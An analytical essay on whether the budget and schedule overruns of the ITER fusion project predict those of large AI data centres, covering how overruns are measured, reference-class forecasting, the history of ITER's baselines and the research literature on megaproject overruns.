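# Does ITER's record of overruns predict the cost and schedule of large AI infrastructure?

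## What is being compared, and what would it take for ITER to predict it?

ITER is an international nuclear fusion experiment under construction in southern France. Its budget has grown from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion, and the start of its research has slipped to 2034. Technology companies and governments are now building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), some of which will cost more than ITER and are scheduled to take only a few years. ITER's history may be a useful guide to how late and how expensive these data centres will be, but only if its troubles are typical of large projects rather than peculiar to ITER.

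### What the projects consist of

ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets confine a plasma (a gas of charged particles) hot enough for hydrogen nuclei to fuse. According to *In a Few Lines*, an overview on ITER's website, the machine should yield 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. It will not generate electricity. Nobody has built a tokamak of this size. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States share the cost. They contribute about nine-tenths of the project's value in kind, by making and delivering components, systems or buildings instead of paying cash. The central organisation must then assemble roughly a million components.

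A frontier data centre is one of the largest sites on which companies train or run the most capable AI models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes it as a group of buildings full of computers, and most of the engineering follows from how much electricity those computers use. Power comes from the grid through a substation, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, usually with diesel generators in reserve. The chips sit in cabinet-like racks, and network equipment links the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one task. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which takes it to chillers or cooling towers outside.

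Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a data centre's capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment: $26 billion for servers and network, and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. So about two-thirds of the money buys manufactured equipment. ITER also consists largely of manufactured parts, but its members make them for a single machine, while a data centre's owner buys thousands of the same rack.

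A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Chips process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 trillion trillion operations on the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Companies use the same kinds of chips to run finished models for customers, so a late building can delay both training and customer use.

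Safety infrastructure here means facilities and systems for testing, securing, containing or verifying AI models. Examples are an isolated computing cluster for testing a dangerous model, or equipment that would let one government check how another uses its chips. Some of it belongs inside ordinary data centres, where it is not easy to add. Epoch AI points out that a gigawatt site involves thousands of construction workers from several organisations, who would all need vetting, and that satellites can identify its cooling equipment.

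### How to measure an overrun

The two basic formulas are short:

cost overrun = (actual cost ÷ estimated cost) − 1

schedule overrun = (actual duration ÷ planned duration) − 1

The estimates come from a baseline, which is the approved scope, budget and schedule used to measure later results. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) studied hydroelectric dams for a Canadian public inquiry in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*. They measured each schedule from the decision to build until the dam began to earn revenue, and removed inflation from the costs.

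An invented example shows how much the results of these formulas can vary with the figures chosen. A university approves a laboratory at the start of 2020 for $1,000 million and plans to open it in four years. It opens after six, so the schedule overrun is 6 ÷ 4 − 1, or 50%. The bills add up to $1,500 million, which is $1,250 million in 2020 prices. Before approving the project, the university had announced it at $800 million. After approval, it signed contracts for $1,150 million, and during the project it added a floor for $100 million. These last three figures are also in 2020 prices.

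| Comparison | Calculation | Cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Approved budget, inflation left in | 1,500 ÷ 1,000 − 1 | 50% |
| Approved budget, 2020 prices | 1,250 ÷ 1,000 − 1 | 25% |
| First announcement, 2020 prices | 1,250 ÷ 800 − 1 | 56% |
| Signed contracts, 2020 prices | 1,250 ÷ 1,150 − 1 | 9% |
| Approved budget, 2020 prices, extra floor left out | 1,150 ÷ 1,000 − 1 | 15% |

All five answers are correct. The measured overrun on real projects also depends on the baseline. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) reports that estimates rose by an average of 63.4% between the first figure and the formal decision to build, and by another 19.7% between that decision and the start of construction. During construction, costs came in 4.5% below the latest estimate. The same Dutch railway could therefore show a large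 overrun against its first estimate and none against the estimate at groundbreaking.

Researchers disagree about which budget to use as the baseline for measuring overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, objected that using the budget at the decision to build can inflate overruns, and preferred the budget at contract. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the choice depends on the question. The contract budget suits a study of contractors, and the budget at the decision to build suits a study of whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost. That seems right. Outsiders forecasting an AI data centre often have only a publicly announced date and price, so past results measured from announcements would help them most.

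The Victorian Government's *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021) used that kind of baseline, the earliest public commitment, for 379 finished projects in 14 countries. It counted a project as over budget only if it exceeded its estimate by more than 5%, and as late only if it missed its date by more than six months. By that rule, 53% of the transport projects went over budget, compared with 86% in the data of Flyvbjerg and colleagues. Yet the average overrun across all transport projects was 28% in both. The samples differ in other ways too, but the share of projects that overrun is more sensitive to the choice of threshold than the average overrun is.

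Inflation matters most for slow projects. At 3% a year, inflation alone adds about 6% to the cost of a two-year project and about 80% to that of a twenty-year project. A comparison in current prices would therefore make ITER look worse than the data centre even if neither project had made any mistakes. Cantarelli and colleagues name the mixing of current and constant prices as the main reason published averages disagree.

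Changes of scope are harder to treat fairly. *Megaprojects and Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter, 2003) reported large overruns on the Great Belt and Øresund links, two Scandinavian sea crossings. The links' managers objected that politicians had approved some of the design changes, for instance to protect the environment, and that the cost of those changes should not count. The three researchers counted it because the people who decided to build had not known about it. Data centres can also shrink. According to Epoch AI, the developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight site in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four. The simple formula could record that as a saving, although the customer gets about half the capacity, so cost per gigawatt would be a better measure. Schedules are also hard to compare, because a data centre opens in stages. A site whose first building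 starts on time can still reach full power a year late.

### Forecasting from the plan and from the record

One way to forecast when a project will finish is to list its tasks, estimate each one, add up the estimates and allow for the problems that come to mind. This is the inside view. Taking the outside view means setting the plan aside and looking at how similar projects turned out. The distinction goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that neglecting the spread of past results is perhaps the major source of error in forecasting.

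Flyvbjerg (2006) retells an example of Kahneman's in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and each member wrote down how long the work would take. The guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. The expert had known the record all along but had still written down a guess in line with everyone else's.

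The plan still has some value. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) contains a sensible rule for reconciling the inside and outside views. An unbiased inside estimate should either match the outside view or come with clear evidence of why the project carries more or less risk. A company that expects to build its data centre on time, despite the general record of large projects, may be right, but it should provide that evidence. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that comparable projects are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies. Both limits could apply to AI.

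A reference class is a set of completed projects similar enough to the new one for their results to inform a forecast. It has to be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) describe choosing the class as "both art and science" in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*.

Forecasters can use a reference class to estimate how likely an overrun of a given size is. Suppose ten projects had cost overruns of −10, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 100 and 400%. Half of them stayed at or below 20%, so 20% is the P50, meaning a similar project has a 50% chance of staying at or below it. Eight of the ten stayed at or below 60%, so 60% is the P80. The average is about 66%, higher than the P80, because the 400% overrun pulls it up.

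Real data can be just as lopsided. Among the 269 dams for which Flyvbjerg and Budzier had cost figures, the average overrun was 96% and the median (the P50) only 32%. The worst case, the Visegrad dam, overran by 5,142%, and without it the average falls to about 77%. A forecaster who knew only Visegrad would expect the next dam to cost more than fifty times its budget, while one who knew only a dam from the 23% that did not overrun would expect no overrun.

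A forecaster who has only ITER is in the same position. A single result has no spread, so it can't provide a P50 or a P80, or show whether ITER is in the middle of its class or at the edge. ITER also comes to mind because it went badly, and an example chosen for that reason will tend to exaggerate the risk. If it had been picked at random from a set of comparable projects, a second random pick would have been as likely to overrun by more as by less. A forecaster can still use one case to prove that an outcome is possible and to identify its causes, then look for those causes in other projects.

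### The argument under test

Set out in full, the inference from ITER to AI runs as follows:

1. ITER overran its budget and schedule greatly.
2. ITER is typical of large projects.
3. AI infrastructure is the same kind of project.
4. So AI infrastructure will overrun similarly.

To show that ITER greatly overran, we would need to compare its costs with an early approved baseline, in constant prices and for a machine of roughly unchanged scope. The claim would fail if inflation and additions to the machine explained most of the growth. This is hard to check because members deliver parts rather than cash, so no single set of accounts covers the full cost. The project is also unfinished, so any overrun is provisional. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) accepts the current estimate of an unfinished project as a stand-in for its final cost only when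 the work is at least 75% complete. The size of the delay also depends on the baseline. ITER describes full magnetic energy in 2036 as three years late, but that is relative to the 2016 plan, made six years into construction.

Calling ITER typical could mean that it overran, as most such projects do, or that it overran by a typical amount, which is a much bolder claim. The evidence for the first is strong. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine in ten megaprojects (projects of roughly $1 billion or more that take years and involve many parties) overrun, and that overruns occur in the private sector as well as the public. As for the size of the overrun, a budget that grows from €5 billion to €20 billion has overrun by 300% before any correction for inflation. Flyvbjerg and Budzier report average overruns ranging from 1% for solar plants to 122% for nuclear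 power, with roads at 24%. Defending the bolder claim would require showing that ITER falls near the middle of some sensible reference class.

Whether AI infrastructure is the same kind of project as ITER depends mainly on whether data centres share the causes of ITER's overruns, and little on price. Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that projects do best when they are fast and modular and worst when they are slow and bespoke. By that standard data centres look very different from ITER, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years. But a gigawatt power supply is not a routine purchase, and some data centre designs are new. Once enough sites are finished, a statistical test could help settle the question. The dam study used a test that compares the ranked results of two groups, and found that dams' cost overruns were statistically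 indistinguishable from those of rail and tunnel projects but clearly worse than those of roads. The answer may also differ between AI projects, since a government's first secure testing facility may not have the same overruns as a company's tenth data hall.

The conclusion holds only if "similarly" and "typical" refer to the same feature of ITER's record. If ITER is typical only in having overrun, it follows only that AI projects will probably overrun by some amount, which a forecaster could have learned from the other nine-tenths of megaprojects without looking at ITER. The conclusion would also fail if the builders had already padded their announced dates and budgets for past overruns, because a further correction would count the same risk twice. The best evidence for or against it is the record of finished data centres, compared with what their owners first announced. Where that record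 is long enough, it should outweigh even a good analogy with a fusion reactor.

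## How did ITER's budget and schedule grow, and why?

ITER has followed four main plans since its members signed their agreement in 2006. Each of the last three set a later start date for operation, and none included an agreed cost for the whole project.

### The four plans

The two most important dates in these plans are first plasma, when the machine first holds a plasma, and the start of deuterium-tritium operation years later. Deuterium and tritium are the two heavy forms of hydrogen the machine needs to produce 500 megawatts.

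| Plan | Cost of the whole project | Price basis | First operation | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 agreement and early schedule | About €5 billion | Seldom stated | 2016, then 2018 | 2026 |
| 2010 baseline | No official total; roughly €13 billion if scaled up from Europe's share | Europe's share in 2008 prices | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2016 baseline | No official total; €18–22 billion to first plasma in an ITER draft | Not stated | December 2025 | 2035 |
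| 2024 baseline | No official total; €5 billion more for the central organisation | Not stated | 2034 | 2039 |

Accounts of ITER give its original date for first plasma as anything from 2016 to 2020, because they start from different plans. The 2016 date comes from the plan in place when the members signed the ITER agreement, which allowed about ten years for construction. World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* gives the original date as 2018, and reports that the ITER Council, the members' governing body, moved it to November 2019 in July 2010. The 2020 date seems to be November 2019 rounded up. November 2019 is the best starting point for measuring delay, since the Council agreed to it in the year construction began.

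A 14-member outside committee reviewed the 2016 baseline before ITER's members adopted it. The committee was led by Albrecht Wagner, a former head of the German physics laboratory DESY. According to *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats* (Kramer, 2016), the committee called December 2025 the earliest possible date for first plasma. That date did not yet account for limits on the members' budgets, and ITER could meet it only by postponing work on parts for deuterium-tritium operation, delaying that operation to 2032. The final 2016 baseline kept 2025 for first plasma and put deuterium-tritium operation in 2035.

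The plan in force in July 2010 allowed about 16.7 years from that date to reach deuterium-tritium operation. The current plan implies about 29 years from the same date, a schedule overrun of roughly 74%. The same calculation for first operation gives an overrun of more than 150%, but it compares different milestones, because the machine that starts up in 2034 should be much more complete than the one in the older plans.

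ITER's official dates and costs have moved in jumps, some time after the project's managers knew that the old ones were wrong. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), managers had made it clear since October 2020 that first plasma in 2025 was no longer achievable, but they did not propose a replacement plan until June 2024. In the meantime, Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that provides Europe's contribution, kept the 2016 milestones in its cost estimates. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings* (2025), the agency's estimate for the end of 2023 was therefore substantially too low. The official figures in 2023 left out most of an increase that became official a year later.

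### Why nobody has a total cost

ITER's members, not its central organisation, pay for most of the parts, and the organisation's books do not show what those parts cost. Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) explains that each package of components has an agreed value. A member receives credit for part of that value, whatever the work cost, when it reaches a milestone and the central organisation has checked the paperwork. If two members each make a component with a credit of 100, and one spends 90 while the other spends 180, ITER's books show 100 for both.

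The credits therefore help members divide the work, but they don't measure its cost well. ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* adds that member governments do not have to publish their actual costs for most components. The figures they do publish differ in currency, price year and allowance for risk.

The often-quoted estimate of €18–22 billion comes from a document that ITER drafted for the US Congress in 2016. Kramer reported that the estimate was based on Europe's figure of €6.6 billion for its own contributions and the central organisation's figure of €6.9 billion for its operations, and that it covered costs only up to first plasma. In the same draft, ITER noted that scaling up the American estimate would give $49.5 billion, or €44 billion, but called that result "highly inaccurate". ITER objected mainly that procurement and contracts cost much more in the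 United States. It also pointed out that the American estimate of $6.5 billion for a 9% share included a 50% contingency. Without the contingency, that share would be about $4.3 billion, which scales up to about $48 billion. The $49.5 billion total therefore seems to exclude the contingency already. If so, the contingency cannot explain the gap between that total and ITER's €18–22 billion.

In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated that the whole project would cost about $65 billion. ITER also rejected that figure and stood by a total of around €20 billion. The disagreement is hard to settle because neither side had the other members' actual costs. ITER was right that one expensive member's costs are a poor guide to those of the other six. But ITER's own range also started from partial figures, and the outside committee had just warned that ITER's estimates contained no contingency and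 "cannot yet be considered to be reliable".

Europe's accounts are the best source on what has happened since. The European Court of Auditors put the cost of Europe's obligations at €25.8 billion at the end of 2024, up from €21.6 billion a year earlier, both in 2024 prices. It attributed the increase of about €4.2 billion mainly to the 2024 baseline. Part of the increase is Europe's share of the central organisation's extra €5 billion, which at 45% would come to about €2.3 billion.

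A year later Fusion for Energy had raised the estimate to €27.6 billion, now in 2025 prices. About €23.3 billion of this is for building ITER, €2.5 billion for operating it and €0.6 billion for support from 2043. The remaining €1.1 billion is for other fusion projects. Inflation accounts for some of the year's rise. In 2008 prices the estimate grew by about €0.9 billion, of which the agency attributed €0.4 billion to the new ITER baseline. Most of the rest came from a building for maintenance and radioactive waste, and from risks at a separate facility for testing fusion materials.

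These figures suggest that the usual total is too low. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) repeats the trade publication NucNet's estimate of €22 billion for the whole project. Europe now expects to spend €23.3 billion, in 2025 prices, on construction alone, and that covers only its 45.46% share. Dividing the cost by the share gives a total of about €51 billion. This total is as doubtful as the American one, because it assumes that Chinese or Indian factories cost as much as European ones. The total in today's money is probably well above €22 billion, but nobody outside the member governments can say by how much.

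Europe's estimate for construction is the most useful series for measuring the overrun in constant prices. EU governments set it at €6.6 billion in 2010, in 2008 prices. Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018) reported that it had since risen by more than €5 billion, or 82%, which implies about €12 billion. By the end of 2025 it had reached €16.0 billion, still in 2008 prices.

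| Date of estimate | Europe's construction cost, 2008 prices | Increase since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | €6.6 billion | – |
| 2018 | About €12 billion | 82% |
| End of 2025 | €16.0 billion | 142% |

Europe's part has overrun its 2010 estimate by about 140%, much less than the 300% implied by the headline figures. This comparison excludes any growth between 2006 and 2010, and some of the later growth came from changes to the machine. Fusion for Energy had committed only 56% of the construction money by the end of 2025, short of the 75% threshold in the study of nuclear waste storage, so the overrun could still change considerably.

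### What the 2034 date measures

ITER describes first plasma in the 2016 plan as a brief test in hydrogen, with a current of 100,000 amperes and little scientific value. Several important parts would not have been ready, including the divertor, which absorbs the most intense heat at the bottom of the chamber, and the blocks that shield the chamber wall. The project would then have stopped to install them, in four stages of assembly and operation, and reached the full current of 15 million amperes in 2033.

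The delays gave suppliers time to finish the divertor and shield blocks, so the managers dropped the early test. Under the 2024 plan, the machine will start up in 2034 with these parts installed, then run for 27 months of research, reaching full current by the end of that phase. Full magnetic energy, another milestone in both plans, means running the magnets at full strength.

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Slip |
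|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, brief test | 2034, start of research | 9 years, but not the same milestone |
| Fusion with deuterium only | About 2035 | 2035 | About none |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

Quoting nine years therefore overstates the delay since 2016, but three or four years may understate it. *The ITER Project* (Becoulet, 2024) divides deuterium-tritium operation into two phases. The first is meant to reach the planned tenfold energy gain, but it exposes the machine to only about 1% of the neutrons in its specification. Full exposure has to wait for the second phase, which has no date in the presentation. The auditors also report that the project's end has slipped 17 years, from 2042 to 2059. The three-year and four-year slips add to earlier ones, and deuterium-tritium operation is now about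 12 years later than the Council planned in 2010.

### What caused the growth

ITER's managers and its outside reviewers emphasise different causes. In July 2024 Pietro Barabaschi, the director-general, listed five: the Covid-19 pandemic, the difficulty of first-of-a-kind components (parts built to a design nobody has completed before), poor quality in design and manufacturing, weaknesses in project culture, and overly optimistic planning. ITER's own report of the press conference gave only the pandemic and the repairs as major causes. The 2016 committee emphasised the missing contingency and the weak relationship between the central organisation and the agencies that supply the parts.

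The timing supports the reviewers' emphasis. By 2018, two years before the pandemic, more than half of the growth in Europe's construction estimate since 2010 had occurred, as had eight of the twelve years of delay to deuterium-tritium operation. The pandemic and the recent repairs can explain only the later cost growth and delays.

Construction of ITER started in 2010, before the design was finished. Six years later, the committee found that the final design was 89% complete and that members had built 24% of the components. Changes at that stage are expensive because a manufacturer with a signed contract can charge for altering a part, and the altered part may no longer fit the next one. Fusion for Energy calls such change requests "a major problem" of previous years. Since 2015, a central reserve fund has paid for changes that originate with the central organisation.

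A recent change, though deliberately chosen by ITER's managers, shows how changing one part of the machine can add costs in another. The 2024 plan replaces beryllium with tungsten on the wall that faces the plasma, partly because later fusion reactors are likely to use tungsten. The plasma needs more heating with a tungsten wall, and the European Court of Auditors reports that this will take 48 more gyrotrons, the devices that heat the plasma with powerful radio waves. Europe has offered to make up to 16 of them in return for paying less in cash.

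Some of ITER's parts are difficult to make because they are much larger than anything similar. According to ITER, its main set of magnets weighs more than 6,000 tonnes and stores 41 gigajoules of energy, while the record holder, a magnet in the Atlas experiment at the CERN physics laboratory, weighs 370 tonnes and stores 1.08 gigajoules. The whole tokamak has nearly ten times the volume and weight of the largest existing ones. Manufacturers had no earlier examples to show how long such parts would take to make, and some problems with the parts became visible only after delivery.

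The most damaging defects were in the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma. Workers have to weld its nine sectors into a ring, but the edges of some sectors were out of shape, so the joints would not have fitted the planned welding. In slides from after assembly resumed, Becoulet lists all five sectors that had left manufacture as needing repair. Two had been repaired, two were under repair and one was waiting. The other four were still in manufacture.

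Cooling pipes on the thermal shields had also corroded. These shields are panels between the vessel and the magnets that keep heat from reaching the magnets, which operate at about −269 °C. According to the same slides, the repair involved fitting new pipes, machining two millimetres off the panels to remove possible corrosion, and polishing the panels to replace their silver coating. ITER also ordered at least three new shield sectors in case the repairs failed. It had lowered a first module of the vessel into the assembly pit in May 2022 and had to lift it out again the following year.

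France's nuclear safety authority had already stopped the assembly by then. ITER needed its permission before welding the first sectors together, because the weld would be very hard to reverse. In January 2022 the authority refused, and raised questions about radiation shielding and the misshapen sectors. ITER could not have welded those sectors properly anyway, so regulation was not the only cause of the delay. The halt and the repairs overlapped, and adding their lengths together would overstate the time lost. The halt may even have saved time if it kept ITER from welding faulty parts into place.

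The division of work between members made such problems harder to manage. Manufacturers in Europe and Korea made the nine vessel sectors, which must fit together to within millimetres. Four of the five sectors on the repair list were already at the ITER site, thousands of kilometres from the Korean factory that made them. The 2016 committee praised the management's recent improvements but found that trust between the central organisation and the members' agencies "is still not deep". Responsibility and cost also fall on different bodies. Only the central organisation deals with the French regulator, yet Fusion for Energy warns that any changes the regulator requires could be very expensive for Europe.

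Members also pay through their ordinary budgets, which can change from year to year. The EU has cut Fusion for Energy's 2021–2027 budget by €1.05 billion, or 18.9%, and France reduced its 2024 payment from €126.6 million to €60 million and postponed the rest. These cuts may partly reflect slow work, since Fusion for Energy committed only 70% of its available operational budget in 2023, so they do not prove that a lack of money was holding the project back. The link between funding and schedule was clearer in 2016, because the committee's dates explicitly depended on members paying whatever the schedule required.

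The pandemic closed factories, delayed shipping and made it difficult to inspect parts, but its direct effect on prices was small. Fusion for Energy attributes €224 million (in 2008 prices), about 1% of its total estimate, to inflation from pandemic shortages and the war in Ukraine combined. That figure excludes the cost of keeping staff and contractors on the project for longer.

Optimistic planning connects many of these causes. The 2016 committee described a best case with no contingency, no shortage of money and the earliest possible date, which ITER then used as its baseline. A project has much less than a 50% chance of meeting a date that depends on everything going well, so even ordinary problems would probably have made ITER late against the 2016 plan. Part of the measured overrun comes from that choice of baseline, and the rest from the defects and disruptions that followed.

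### Approvals and progress up to late 2026

The ITER Council has let work proceed under the 2024 plan without settling its cost. In June 2024 it supported using the plan for monitoring and management, "without prejudice to the overall cost". That November, according to ITER (2024), it supported the plan's "overall approach" and approved a 2025 budget that matched the plan. Fusion for Energy's accounts, signed in May 2026, still describe the updated cost as a proposal that the Council has not approved.

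ITER (2026) reported that Council members welcomed progress under the 2024 baseline at their June 2026 meeting, but it announced no decision on the baseline's total cost. The French regulator agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from national rules on pressure equipment, which ITER expects will save time and money.

Assembly has gone well since it resumed. ITER had installed the sixth of nine vessel modules by July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that Europe's last sector had reached the site by early October. On 25 and 26 November, ITER lowered the seventh module between two that were already in place. The load weighed about 1,400 tonnes, including the lifting equipment, and had as little as 48 millimetres of clearance at the sides, according to Voltgrid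 News. ITER now expects to install the last two modules by early spring 2027. In July, the final one was expected to be installed about a year later.

Two common measures of project performance also look good. The schedule performance index divides the value of the work done by the value of the work planned for that date, and the cost performance index divides the value of the work done by what it cost. An index above 1 means the project is ahead of schedule or under budget. ITER (2025) reported that both indices were above 1 for 2024 and 2025. Becoulet's slides give 0.99 for schedule and 1.14 for cost in 2024, which would put the project slightly behind its new schedule but still under budget.

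Fusion for Energy uses a stricter test, the share of milestones due by a given date that it has completed. Its best result so far was 91%, in 2025, when it still missed about one milestone in eleven.

The Council was also satisfied with the 2010 baseline early on. Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER remains on track* reported that in November 2011 the Council confirmed the project was within the schedule and cost agreed the year before. Less than five years later, first plasma had been delayed by six years. The outside committee in 2016 likewise found no major issues with the new baseline, but by October 2020 the first date in that baseline was out of reach. The evidence for the 2024 plan is stronger because heavy components are already in place and the managers have added time for testing. But the project has so far kept to that plan for about two and a half years out of fifteen.

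The remaining work also differs from the work that has gone well. Once all nine modules are in the pit, ITER must align and weld them into a single sealed vessel, which will weigh about 5,200 tonnes before workers install its internal parts. Six months gained on lifting modules will bring research forward only if the welding and later installation keep pace. A 2012 French decree requires the reactor to be operating before April 2037 unless France grants an extension. Starting in 2034 would leave a margin of roughly three years, but each of the last two baselines delayed first operation by at least six.

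## Is ITER typical of large projects?

Most large projects finish over budget, late or both, and ITER is typical in that respect. Its cost overrun is larger than most, even among nuclear projects, which have one of the worst records of any project type. How much larger is uncertain, because one defensible comparison finds that about two-thirds of nuclear projects had smaller cost overruns than ITER, while another puts the share above 95%.

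### Flyvbjerg's database

The best-known statistics on overruns come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of project management at Oxford who published his first large dataset in 2002. His collection has since grown to more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, the oldest from 1910, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?*, strategy+business' review of Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*. Of these projects, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both. Fewer than 1% kept to their budget and schedule and also delivered the promised benefits.

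The 91.5% figure counts projects that went over budget, finished late, or both, so it is not the share that went over budget. It also does not measure how large the overruns were.

Averages for each type of project are more useful, especially next to the share of projects in the tail, which Flyvbjerg and Gardner define as a cost overrun of 50% or more. energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* and Lewis Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns* reproduce figures from the book, including these:

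| Type of project | Mean cost overrun | Share in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear storage | 238% | 48% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Information technology (IT) | 73% | 18% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

Some project types rank differently in the two columns. Nuclear storage has a much higher mean overrun than the Olympics but a smaller share of projects in the tail, so a few enormous overruns must be raising its mean. IT is a more extreme case. According to strategy+business, the 18% of IT projects in the tail overran by 447% on average. Those projects alone would add about 80 percentage points to the mean overrun for all IT projects. That mean is only 73%, so the other 82% of projects must have come in slightly under budget on average.

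Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they include every project for which they judge the data valid and reliable, so their samples are not random. Some of the data comes from other researchers' studies. The 2002 dataset contained 258 transport projects, with an average cost of $349 million. It grew to 806 projects by 2012 and 2,062 by 2016. Outsiders cannot check much of the data, because the organisations that supply it often insist on non-disclosure agreements.

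The researchers concede that such a sample probably does not represent all projects, but they argue that projects as a whole perform worse than the sample suggests. Projects that keep good data tend to be well managed, and tracking costs may improve performance. Managers of badly overrun projects have a reason to withhold their figures, and managers who do share figures can choose the most flattering ones. These arguments are plausible, but a sample can also be biased the other way, since researchers and auditors often study a project because it went wrong.

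### A second dataset, on energy projects

Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University published a separate study in March 2025 of 662 energy projects in 83 countries from 1936 to 2024. Laura Hurley, writing for the university, reports that the average project cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer. More than 60% of the projects went over budget. Nuclear plants had the largest average cost overrun, at 102.5%.

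Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* gives the study's average cost overruns for some other types: 36.7% for hydropower, 20.7% for geothermal plants and 9.7% for fossil-fuel plants. Solar projects came in 2.2% under budget on average and transmission lines 3.6% under. So nuclear power is near the top and solar near the bottom in both datasets. The average schedule overrun for nuclear projects is also similar, at 64% in the Boston study and 65% in Flyvbjerg's database. But the world has only several hundred reactors and the two teams probably studied many of the same ones, so this similarity is weaker evidence than it looks.

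The two samples differ much more on dams. The Boston average of 36.7% is far below the 96% that Flyvbjerg and Budzier found for hydroelectric dams, though it is close to the median of 32% in their data. A few extreme overruns in only one of the samples could explain much of the gap.

The Boston data also suggest that larger projects overrun by more. The 662 projects together cost $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion, an overrun of about 67%. This is well above the average project's overrun of 40.6% because expensive projects overran more and count for more in the total. Sovacool and Ryu found that cost growth was markedly worse for projects above 1,561 megawatts. ITER will generate no electricity, so it can't be placed exactly on that scale, but a forecaster in 2006 would have had good reason to expect a larger overrun than average from a project of its cost and complexity.

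### What the critics dispute

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who would measure overruns from the contract budget, also criticized the sample in a 2002 study of 258 transport projects by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, and the study's explanation of why projects overrun. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl reposted the study in 2013 as *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that 258 projects could not represent all the world's transport projects, and that a proper sample needed 383. They also accused Flyvbjerg of choosing data selectively and relying too heavily on other people's work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that combining earlier studies is ordinary statistical practice, and that the sample size a survey needs hardly depends on the size of the population, so an opinion poll in Iceland needs about as many people as one in the United States. They added that larger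 datasets had since confirmed the 2002 results.

Flyvbjerg's side is right about sample size, but a larger sample only reduces errors due to chance. If the projects that get into a database differ from those that don't, a sample of 16,000 can be as biased as one of 258. The reply went too far in claiming that any sample size is enough once a result is statistically significant, because significance tests do not detect this kind of bias.

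The critics' counterexamples were also weak. They cited the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which had found that most transport projects came in close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out that the institute had no early cost data for 68% of its projects and assumed that none of those had overrun early. Among 51 projects for which the institute had collected its own figures, 65% went over budget, and the average overrun was 52%. An earlier study by Love found that 55 of 58 Australian transport projects cost more than planned, even when the overrun was measured from the contract.

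A better way to avoid biased samples is to follow every project in a programme, whether or not it goes well. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) does this for the 292 projects in Sweden's national transport plans from 2010 to 2022. Estimates rose by an average of 28% for projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next. Costs rose by only about 7% more after construction was approved. The most common change during planning was close to zero, and a minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the average growth.

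Sweden may not be representative of other countries. Eliasson cites average cost growth elsewhere ranging from 8% for Norwegian roads to 135% for roads funded by American development aid. Still, in Sweden, as in the Netherlands, most of the growth came before construction. By contrast, Europe's construction estimate for ITER has grown by 142% in constant prices since construction began in 2010. That is an unusually large increase for such a late stage, even among projects that overrun.

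The two sides also disagree about causes. The 2002 study concluded that error could not explain the low estimates, and that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying". *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes Love as more cautious about blaming people's behaviour and more interested in the project's scope and content. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019), Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the planning fallacy, the idea that people habitually underestimate the time and cost of their own plans. They argued that the evidence for it in transport came from flawed methods.

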